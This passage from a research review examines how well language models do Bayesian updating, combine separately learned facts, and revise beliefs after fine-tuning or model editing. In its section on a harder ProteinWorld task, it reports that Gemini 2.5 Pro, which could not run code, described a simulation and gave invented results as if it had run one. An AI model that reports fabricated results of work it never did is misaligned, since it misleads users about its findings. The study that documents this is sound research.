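In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used this measure to compare models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They chose it because a scientist who discards a correct hypothesis too early usually does more harm than one who keeps a wrong hypothesis too long. They replaced probabilities of zero with one in a million to keep the score finite.

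Tests of coherence check whether a model's probabilities fit together, so they don't need a correct answer to compare against. The probabilities of war and of no war should add up to 1, a claim should never be more probable than another claim it implies, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. If someone breaks these rules, a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, which is philosophers' term for a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss.

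Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten sets of forecasting questions for each rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke one rule by giving a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bet at those prices would spend 1.23 on two bets that together pay exactly 1. When each question came in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, where a model could see its previous answers, Gemini broke them in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, in one out of 30.

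Some of these violations could be noise, because the researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models' word choice was partly random. Some of the paired questions also differed in meaning. In one pair, one question asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. A simple explanation for the improvement within a chat is that when an earlier answer of 35% is available, the model only has to subtract it from 100.

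An experimenter should therefore ask a fine-tuned model about war and about peace in separate chats. Answers that add up to 1 are then better evidence that both rest on the same learned facts. Coherent answers can still be wrong, though. A model that gives 0.11 for war and 0.89 for peace is coherent, but its forecast leaves out the fleet.

### The same facts in the prompt

To tell whether a model failed to recall the facts or failed to weigh them, experimenters put the same facts in the prompt. Filbry and colleagues found that the result of this control depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to reason before it answers.

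ProteinWorld is an artificial environment in which a model has to identify a protein from laboratory tests. The experiments used five worlds, each with eight types of protein and six tests, all with invented names. The prompt contained every probability distribution the model needed, including the starting probability of each type. This largely removed the problem of background beliefs, because the model had no earlier knowledge of the proteins and didn't have to guess any rates.

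In a small example with four equally likely proteins and one test result, the correct probability was 0.967 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.033 for one called Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it answered immediately. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first and ruled out the other two proteins, but it underweighted the evidence, which favoured Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1. Gemma's answer implied odds of less than 2 to 1. When the model could reason first, it matched the correct answer to three decimal places.

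The full experiment showed the same pattern. When they answered immediately, all five models moved far from the correct probabilities after only a few tests. Three of them also had a reasoning mode, and when they used it they stayed close to the correct probabilities however many tests they had seen. Their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or cases where a model reached its reasoning limit before it finished.

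A harder version of ProteinWorld used formulas with no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) correctly identified the need to simulate the tests many times, but it had no way to run code. It described a simulation anyway and reported invented results, giving a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it approximated instead and gave a probability of exactly zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities added up to 0.42. No later test could have corrected that, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. With access to Python, the model wrote a working simulation and came within 0.015 of the correct probability for all four proteins.

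Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, in which the model has to guess an animal from yes-or-no answers. The game has no external target probability, so they built one from the model's own beliefs. They asked the model how likely each animal was to get a "yes" to each question, combined these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and compared the result with the model's direct judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers. Reasoning helped again, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the researchers measured credence by next-token probabilities for models without reasoning and by stated numbers for models with it, so some of the difference could come from the method of measurement. ProteinWorld is better evidence because its models had to write out their probabilities both with and without reasoning.

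Sun and colleagues found that reasoning can matter more for decisions than for probabilities. With zero or one feature, several models made perfect decisions when they could reason. With three features, GPT-5.5 had a loss of 0.029 without reasoning, of which 0.007 came from inaccurate probabilities and 0.022 from actions that didn't fit its stated probabilities. With medium reasoning the loss fell to 0.005, all of it from the probabilities. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that followed from it only 87% to 90% of the time. An experimenter who asked only whether a kingdom should prepare for war could easily mistake a poor choice of action for a failure to estimate the danger.

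The control should therefore match the main test in everything except where the model gets the facts. If the fine-tuned model has to answer immediately while the control model can reason or run code first, any difference in their results could have nothing to do with memory. Both tests should also use the same wording and the same method of reading the model's credence.

The choice of model to read the prompt also matters. The original model doesn't have the side effects of fine-tuning, such as a weaker ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The fine-tuned model does, but it also has the facts in its weights already. If it treated the prompt as new evidence, it would count the fleet and the pact twice, get odds of 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and answer 0.50, the same answer it would give if it ignored the pact. A model fine-tuned on similar documents about a different invented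 world avoids both problems.

### Training a model to reason like a Bayesian

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to improve the reasoning itself. In the studies below, fine-tuning teaches the model how to weigh evidence, but the evidence for each new case is still in the prompt. In the kingdoms experiment, by contrast, the model learns the evidence through fine-tuning and has to work out what follows from it.

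*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests a model as an assistant that recommends flights. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers compared the model with a Bayesian assistant, a program that keeps a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and updates them after every choice. Even this ideal assistant picks the right flight only 81% of the time after five rounds, because the choices don't fully reveal the user's preferences.

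Most of the tested models hardly improved after the first round. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and human participants reached 47%. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. This resembles the answer of 0.20 in the fleet-and-pact example, where the model relies on what is usual and ignores the evidence about the particular case. When the users were real people, the same assumptions gave good results from the start because many people prefer cheap flights, but the models still didn't learn from each person's choices.

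The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three smaller models. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after five rounds. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

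| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models trained to copy a Bayesian assistant, which was sometimes wrong, did better than models trained on the right answers. Early in a conversation, the evidence isn't enough to determine the right answer, so training on that answer gives a model little guidance about how to use the evidence. The assistant always recommends the best guess the evidence supports, and models trained on its recommendations matched them about 80% of the time.

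The models also did better on tasks they hadn't trained on. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. The models therefore learned something more general than which flights to recommend. But all three tasks involve inferring a user's preferences from choices, and forecasting a war differs more from these tasks than they do from each other.

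The poor results before training seem to conflict with the near-perfect ones in ProteinWorld. This is partly because Qiu and colleagues tested older models that hadn't been trained to reason at length, and asking them to reason step by step didn't help much. The tasks also differ. ProteinWorld gives the model every rate and leaves it to do the calculation, while the flight task requires the model to infer preferences from choices. A kingdoms experiment with stated rates is more like ProteinWorld, and one with only stories about fleets and pacts is more like the flight task, so a model that succeeds at the first might still fail at the second.

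Agreement with a Bayesian assistant doesn't show that a model reaches its answers in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma. On the paper's test, the model that learned from the Bayesian assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model that learned from correct answers. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed, it still tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its third.

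The researchers used probes to estimate what each model had inferred about the user's preferences. This information appeared in the middle layers of both models and was more accurate in the Bayes-trained one. To test whether the models used it, the researchers averaged the activity from conversations that strongly suggested a particular preference, such as for low prices, and blended that average into a model's activity partway through another conversation. If the model uses this information, its recommendation should change when the new preference favours a different flight and otherwise stay the same. Averaged over both kinds of case, the Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance.

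Giving that model the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised its score only to 0.61, so better beliefs alone didn't close the gap. In another test, the researchers put the beliefs they had decoded from each model into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayes-trained model's agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%, but it raised the other model's from 69% to 78%, which suggests that the other model had information about the user that it wasn't using.

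This is better evidence of Bayesian reasoning than correct recommendations alone, but it isn't conclusive. Changing the activity at a single point had no effect, so the researchers had to change it across eight layers and more than 30 tokens. Such a broad change shows that the information matters, but not how the model uses it to reach a recommendation.

Other training methods support the idea that a model learns more from a full probability than from a single answer. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues had a language model write thousands of short scenarios, mostly about sport and health, each with a program that computed the correct probabilities. They then fine-tuned small models to reproduce the whole distribution. This worked better than training them on its average alone, and the models also improved on scenarios with an unfamiliar structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate than Llama 3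 8B without this fine-tuning, even though Gemini is far larger. This may be partly because each program contains assumptions about the scenario that a reader might reasonably not share.

Better probabilities don't always lead to better decisions. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on forecasts of severe hail, rewarding either accurate probabilities or good decisions. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced the loss from inaccurate beliefs by 0.125, but the total loss fell by only 0.024 when the model made its decisions in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions reduced the total loss by 0.184, but the loss from inaccurate beliefs fell by only 0.020. A model can learn to issue sensible hail warnings without getting much better at estimating how likely hail is.

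None of these studies tested whether a model trained to weigh evidence in a prompt can also weigh facts it learned in training. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a model on worked examples of probability estimates about many other invented worlds, then teaching it the facts about fleets and pacts. As with other worked inferences, the training texts would have to leave out any forecast for the world with the fleets and pacts.

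## Can a model combine facts it learned separately into one probability?

A language model can estimate how strongly one thing predicts another even if it has never seen the two together, but it may first have to write down what connects them. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step-by-step?*, showed this with small models in artificial worlds where every correct probability could be calculated. They also proved that a simplified learner must behave the same way.

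### A chain of probabilities

Suppose that documents about a second invented world give three rates. After a failed harvest, 90% of kingdoms run short of food. Of the kingdoms that run short, 80% go to war, compared with 10% of the others. No document mentions harvests and war together. Let A be a failed harvest, B a food shortage and C a war. If the harvest affects war only through the food supply, then

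p(C given A) = p(B given A) × p(C given B) + p(not B given A) × p(C given not B)

p(C given A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

If 30% of all kingdoms run short of food, the base rate of war is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A model that can't connect the harvest with war might therefore answer 0.31, while one that treats the shortage as certain would answer 0.80. A model that leaves out the chance of war without a shortage would answer 0.72, which is hard to tell apart from the correct 0.73. If only 50% of failed harvests led to a shortage, the correct answer would be 0.45 and the same mistake would give 0.40, which is easier to detect.

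### Small models with and without written steps

Prystawski and colleagues built Bayesian networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. They chose networks in which some distant variables strongly predicted each other, because otherwise a model could score well by giving every variable its base rate. For each of ten networks, they trained a small model from scratch on a million samples, each a list of values such as "X17=0" and "X52=1". The samples contained no probabilities, so the model had to learn them from how often values occurred together.

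Most models saw only part of the network at a time. A sample covered one variable and its neighbours within a few arrows, and each of these had a 20% chance of being left out. The researchers also kept 25 strongly related pairs apart, so that the two variables never appeared in the same sample. They then gave the model the value of one variable in a pair and measured the probability it gave to the other, in three ways:

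- In direct prediction, the model gives the probability immediately.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers list the variables that carry the influence from one to the other. The model fills in a value for each and then gives the probability.
- In free generation, the model chooses which variables to write down, and continues until it reaches the one in question.

They ran the second and third methods ten times for each question and averaged the results, because a single run can miss the right probability. In the harvest example, the model writes either that there is a shortage and answers 0.80, or that there is none and answers 0.10. Nine runs in ten should mention a shortage, so the average approaches the correct 0.73. Written steps were less accurate than direct prediction with only one or two runs, but more accurate with more than three. A large model could avoid this noise by writing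 out the whole calculation in one answer.

The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the correct probability) for the pairs kept apart. The figures come from the first version of the paper. The last column is a control in which the model filled in values for irrelevant variables.

| What each training sample contained | Direct | Scaffolded | Free | Irrelevant steps |
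|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 variables | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| A neighbourhood of the network | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| A neighbourhood of a different network | 0.104 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.104 |

In the middle row, a typical error falls from about 0.19 with direct prediction to about 0.10 with free generation. Irrelevant steps make almost no difference, so the improvement doesn't come simply from producing more text. Direct prediction was already nearly perfect in the top row, where every sample contained everything, including the pairs that the other models never saw together. For the final version, the researchers separated those pairs in the top row too. Free generation still had no substantial advantage there, but it kept its advantage for models trained on the right neighbourhoods.

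In the bottom row, the variables that appeared together were mostly unrelated, so the model had no reliable links to chain. Its direct answers stayed close to the base rate, at a mean squared distance of 0.029 in the final version. After training on the right neighbourhoods, the distance was 0.115, compared with 0.134 for scaffolded answers. Direct answers therefore drift strongly towards the base rate when a model has learned few useful links, but only slightly when it has learned good ones. A model that has learned about harvests, shortages and war might give a direct answer between 0.31 and 0.73.

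After training on the right neighbourhoods, free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, although the model had to find the useful steps itself. About 70% of the time, it wrote down a set of variables that carried all the influence between the pair. Training on neighbourhoods also took less data. A model that saw all the variables, with no pairs kept apart, needed about 650 million tokens before its direct answers were as accurate as free generation was after about 200 million tokens of neighbourhoods.

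### The reasoning gap

Prystawski and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between written steps and direct prediction the reasoning gap. Their theorem says that, under certain assumptions, chaining through the intermediate variables gives an average estimate closer to the truth than direct prediction does. It assumes that:

- the variables form a single chain, in which each depends only on the one before;
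- only neighbours in the chain ever appear together in training;
- the learner finds the best possible compromise between matching its training data and spreading probability evenly over all values;
- the conditional probabilities are "doubly stochastic", which for yes-or-no variables means that the chance of C given B and the chance of C given not B add up to 1.

For neighbouring variables, the learner balances matching the data, which favours the true probability, against spreading probability evenly, which favours 0.5 for a yes-or-no variable. The best compromise is a weighted average of the true probability and 0.5. For variables that never appear together, there are no data to match, so the learner predicts 0.5.

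Chaining uses only the answers about neighbours, each of which mixes the truth with 0.5. Suppose the weights are 0.9 on the truth and 0.1 on 0.5. The proof shows that chaining two such answers gives another mixture of the truth and 0.5, with a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the truth. This requires the doubly stochastic condition, which ensures that an even spread at one step stays even at the next. The chained answer's error is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 times that of the direct answer. With rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the truth is 0.74, the chained answer is 0.69 and the direct answer is 0.50. Longer chains put less weight on the truth, but never zero, so the chained answer is always closer to the truth than the direct answer, unless the truth is 0.5 and both are right.

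The original harvest example breaks the last assumption, because 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 0.9. The researchers say they could relax this assumption for a learner that mixes the truth with the base rate instead of with an even spread. Real models seem closer to that kind of learner, since their direct answers drifted towards base rates rather than 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this drift. The theorem also covers only the average of many runs, so it doesn't rule out large errors in a single run.

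### Two-step questions over invented facts

Researchers have mostly tested large models on easier questions, which have one certain answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 groups of three names, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. Russ, for instance, is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer a two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to recall that Russ is married to Hay, whom the question doesn't name, and then where Hay was born.

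The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the separate facts, wording each in 30 ways. For 450 of the groups, the training data also included the two-step question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 groups. All four models recalled the single facts and answered the two-step questions well when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

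A model might raise the probability of the right city without making it the top choice, and accuracy would miss this. Balesni and colleagues therefore measured the loss for Llama and Qwen, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was about the same for the right cities as for cities shuffled at random among the questions, so even the probabilities gave no sign that the models had connected the two facts.

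One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. A model processes its input layer by layer, so it can't use a spouse's name that it finds in layer 20 to look up a birthplace stored in layer 10. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Forcing Llama to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second ones didn't help, nor did training it, in a separate test, to represent the spouse's name internally while it read the question.

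Putting both facts in the same training document did help. Llama then answered some two-step questions immediately, and it also answered some without any fine-tuning when both facts were in its prompt. Its accuracy fell when the facts of three other groups separated the two facts in a document, and returned to chance with ten other groups, although the loss remained better than chance. Success with a shared document is weaker evidence that the model combines facts, because it can learn to link Russ directly with Showing when both names occur in one text.

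*The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of a paper by Balesni and colleagues, reported a complete failure to combine separately learned facts. They changed that conclusion after a later experiment. They taught Llama facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama had learned before fine-tuning that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions immediately. It knew the real-world facts only about 65% of the time, so it would have scored about 65% if it had combined the facts perfectly. The researchers see no shortcut that could explain the result, because no text outside the experiment mentions these people.

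They conclude that models can combine two facts if one was learned before fine-tuning. But in every set the new fact came first and the familiar one second, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can combine them in the reverse order, and there are reasons to doubt that it can.

### Why the second fact matters

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model has to use the name linking the two facts in two different ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as input, and the internal activity that produces a name may not work for looking up facts about that person.

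Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for a similar explanation in small models they trained from scratch on facts made of symbols. The models learned all the facts, but the two-step training questions used only some of them. The models could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been used in those training questions, even if the first had not. If the second fact had not been used, they failed however long they trained.

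The researchers traced this to where the model looks up facts. In a two-step question, the model had identified the intermediate entity by the fifth of its eight layers, so the later layers had to look up the second fact. For a single fact, the model had already found the answer by the fifth layer, and the later layers only converted it into output. Training on single facts therefore didn't teach the later layers to look them up, and they learned to do so only for facts that appeared in two-step training questions. Training the later layers directly on internal representations of the other facts largely removed the problem. So did a looped design that runs the same layers twice, which lets the second pass use everything the first pass can use.

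Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary sentences. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could recall 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added texts that combined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. With the best format, the models answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group who hadn't appeared in training questions. Accuracy never rose above 2% for people who had appeared only in plain biographies.

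Even the 76% may partly be recall, because the added texts gave facts about the friends and enemies of those same people. Texts that spelled out the middle step, naming the friend before giving the friend's birthday, didn't help by themselves. Models learned to answer immediately only from texts that left out the name, as the questions did. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

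Both studies used small models and didn't let them write out intermediate steps. Their results do fit the Scala experiment, where Llama could have used the second fact in many ways during its original training. The fantasy kingdoms are similar because the model newly learns that a kingdom contains a city called Necross, but already associates such names with death. The name might therefore influence its forecast even if it answers immediately. In the harvest example, the rates linking harvest to shortage and shortage to war are both invented, so an immediate answer is more likely to miss the connection.

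### Immediate answers from larger models

Models have become much better at combining facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer questions immediately, without writing out any reasoning. One question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose combinations of facts that were unlikely to occur in any text and had many possible answers, so guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

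| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on questions that required combining four facts. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the whole set correctly, so the questions were answerable. Evans's primer describes Greenblatt's results as a notable update on earlier work. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

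For Opus 4 and Gemini, Greenblatt added filler after the question, in the form of a count from 1 to 300. The count carries no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Without the filler, Gemini's score on two facts fell from 60% to 46%, and Opus 4's from 31% to 17%. Experiments that compare immediate answers with written reasoning should therefore include a condition with filler of similar length. Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others because it has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

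How often models combine facts also depends on the type of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. *Omanic* (2026) is a set of multi-step questions that also provides each step separately. When models had answered every step of a question correctly on its own, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time if they had to answer immediately.

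Longer chains of reasoning may be hard to learn by training alone. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to answer two-, three- and four-step questions immediately. The models could learn this, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

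Some probabilities don't require a chain, however. A fleet and a pact each bear directly on the chance of war, so the model can recall both facts at once and then combine them. Greenblatt tested something similar by asking for sums of recalled numbers, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades. Models did better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length. On one set of two-number sums, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%.

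Updating on independent evidence has the same form, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms:

log of final odds = log of starting odds + log of the fleet's ratio + log of the pact's ratio

An estimated sum, like an estimated probability, can be nearly right. When Gemini added six numbers, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though half of the totals were above 288. It tended to answer too low, and Greenblatt suggests that it sometimes skips a number. If a model skipped the pact, it would answer 0.50 instead of 0.33. The comparison is limited because Gemini knew these numbers from its original training, while a fine-tuned model would have to use likelihood ratios from facts it had only recently learned.

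### From certain answers to probabilities

Only the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues compared models' probabilities with correct probabilities between 0 and 1. The other tests described here, including those on Russ's spouse and sums of recalled numbers, have answers that are certain once the facts are known. Balesni and colleagues also measured probabilities, but only to see how strongly a model favoured the one correct city.

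Questions with a certain answer are also simpler than questions about probability. To find where Russ's spouse was born, a model follows a single path from Russ to Hay to Showing. To work out the chance of war after a failed harvest, it has to follow two paths, one with a shortage and one without, and weight each by its probability. If a model can't follow one path through newly learned facts without writing out its steps, it probably can't follow two. But a model that can follow one may still ignore the second or weight it wrongly, so high scores on questions with certain answers don't guarantee good probabilities.

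Written reasoning makes both kinds of question easier, as with the birth years of Orwell and Eisenhower, because the model can recall facts one at a time instead of combining them inside the network. The question about war mentions only the harvest, but once the model has written that 90% of failed harvests lead to a shortage, the word "shortage" can prompt it to recall the two rates of war. Recalling the facts is now the hard part. Once they are in the context, the model can calculate the answer from them, as in ProteinWorld.

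Recall can still fail if the training documents always mention the shortage before the harvest, because the reversal curse may stop the model from getting from the harvest to the shortage. The model also has to identify the shortage as a relevant step. The small models found such steps by themselves in free generation, but they had trained only on samples from one network. Fine-tuned models may need training examples of answers with written reasoning. When Balesni and colleagues removed these examples, Llama became much worse at two-step questions, even when it was allowed to reason in writing.

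An experimenter could teach a large model the three rates in separate documents, then ask for the probability of war after a failed harvest, both with and without written reasoning. A single answer near 0.73, the correct answer, could be luck, so a second model should learn that failed harvests lead to shortages 50% of the time instead of 90%. Everything else should stay the same, including the 30% of kingdoms that have shortages overall. The correct answer for the second model is then 0.45, while the base rate of war is 0.31 for both. If both models answer about 0.31 immediately but about 0.73 and 0.45 after writing out their reasoning, they have learned the rates but can combine them only in writing. If their immediate answers also differ by about the right amount, they can combine the rates without writing out their reasoning.

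## Does learning one new fact change the probabilities of related claims?

Suppose a model assigns a high probability to a kingdom going to war because it learned that the kingdom has a large army. If further training teaches it that the army has disbanded, the probability it assigns to war should fall, even if the new texts never mention war.

Researchers call this kind of targeted change model editing. They usually check whether the model gives the new answer to the question it was trained on. Related claims are harder to check, partly because a new fact often leaves open which of them should change. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and it is unclear what probability each option deserves. Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which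 they could calculate the right answers.

### A half-invented world

Hase and colleagues took real people, places and organisations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept ten kinds of fact about them. They then decided which kinds would depend on which others. In their data, where a person studied makes certain occupations more likely, and where they were born makes certain citizenships more likely.

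The training texts covered 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens, using short, formulaic sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The researchers sampled ten sentences for each fact. At least six gave the main answer, but the others could give a different one, so the evidence was noisy. Other sentences labelled claims as true or false, or joined them with "and", "or" and "not". A model with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on these texts, memorised more than 90% of the facts.

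To find the right probabilities, the researchers fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same texts. It is a Categorical-Dirichlet model, which in this case amounts to a simple counting rule. Every possible answer starts with a count of one, and each sentence that gives an answer adds one to that answer's count:

p(answer) = (1 + mentions of that answer) / (number of possible answers + mentions of all answers)

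If a claim depends on another fact, the reasoner averages over the possibilities, just as the harvest example averaged over shortage and no shortage:

p(architect) = sum over all schools of p(school) × p(architect given that school)

Suppose there are only two schools, and the texts place Arthur Green at school A eight times and at school B twice. The probability that he went to A is (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 9/12, or 0.75. If 70% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are architects, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55.

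An edit then teaches the model that Green went to B. If the new sentence counted as one more mention, the probability that he is an architect would fall only to 0.52. The researchers therefore had to decide how many mentions an edit should count as. With a weight of 1,000 mentions, the probability of B rises to 1,003/1,012, or 0.99, and the probability that Green is an architect falls to about 0.11. For their published results, they used the smallest weight that gives the new fact a probability of at least 0.95. In this example, that weight is 168 mentions, and the correct probability that Green is an architect is 0.13.

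### Edits without consequences

Hase and colleagues prepared 5,000 test edits. For each one, they trained the model for 40 steps to complete one bare sentence with the new answer. They used rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers, which limits how it can change the matrix.

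The table covers the edits that should also have changed the likeliest answer to a related question, such as what the person's occupation is. Accuracy is how often the model's top answer matched the ideal reasoner's, and error is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal reasoner's.

| Claim tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
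| The edited fact, such as a person's school | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A related fact, such as the same person's occupation | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another person's school | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another person's occupation | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The model learned the new facts almost perfectly but almost never inferred what followed from them. For example, one edit moved a woman called Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change. The fall from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that the edits damaged the model's knowledge of occupations, because the edits changed the right answers, and a model that kept all its old answers would show the same fall.

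The model was already far from the ideal reasoner before any edit, with an error of 0.34, so the edits account for only the increase of 0.25. Some of the original gap could come from the counting rule, which has a larger effect when there are many possible answers. With a hundred possible schools instead of two, the rule would give school A a probability of only 9/110, or 0.08, if it had eight of ten mentions. A model that had simply learned how often each school was mentioned would give about 0.8.

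The edits also made the model's probabilities less coherent. The probability it gives to "San Salvador University" as the end of a sentence about Coates's education should equal the probability it gives to "true" as a label for the complete sentence, but the average gap between the two rose from 0.38 to 0.53. The edits had little effect on other kinds of incoherence. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after. The probabilities of claims joined with "and" were off by 0.34, and those of claims joined with "or" by 0.22, both before and after the edits. The model had memorised many sentences containing these words but apparently hadn't learned what the words meant.

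### Was it a fair test?

The ideal reasoner works out a person's occupation from their school alone, which a sensible reader might not do. The training texts normally stated both, but the ideal reasoner uses the stated occupations only to learn what graduates of each school tend to do. Someone who had read several times that Coates was a Hollywood producer would probably still think so after learning that she had studied somewhere else. The model's answer could therefore have stayed the same because the texts stated the occupation directly, not because the model failed to connect school and occupation. A stricter test would ask about people whose occupations never appear in the texts.

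An edit of one bare sentence also gives a model little reason to revise anything else. Hase and colleagues point out that such an edit comes without a source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. They also doubt that a few training steps could trigger a revision of beliefs at all. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token in a fixed set of texts, and never requires it to take in new information and adjust what it learned earlier. Raising the probability of one completion is more of the same training, so there is no obvious reason it would also change the probabilities of claims that follow from the new fact.

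The model was also tiny. The researchers accept that a larger one might do better, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one. Later studies have tested larger models, but mostly on consequences that follow with certainty from the new fact.

The best-known test is RippleEdits, which checks six kinds of effect. *PropMEND* (2025) describes several of them. Some questions ask about a fact that follows logically from the edited one, for example after an edit gives a person a brother. Others ask the model to combine the edited fact with something else it knows, or to recognise the same person under another name. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change a model's weights handled fewer than half of these effects correctly. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, and larger models were more robust. So the failure to draw consequences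 is not limited to a model with 83 million weights.

The editing method may matter more than the model's size. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, spread to neighbouring topics. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, might make a model worse at questions about allergies. All eight methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage close to the target topic and less further away, but each had its own pattern. Each method's pattern was nearly identical in three other models, the largest with 34 billion weights, so the researchers attribute the patterns to the methods. Removing a fact differs from teaching one, but the result makes it plausible that the rank-1 edits caused a large part of the problem in the Wikidata world.

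The belief-depth tests of Slocum and colleagues support the same conclusion, since synthetic documents did much better than direct editing of weights. *PropMEND* instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to help the consequences of a new fact spread through the model.

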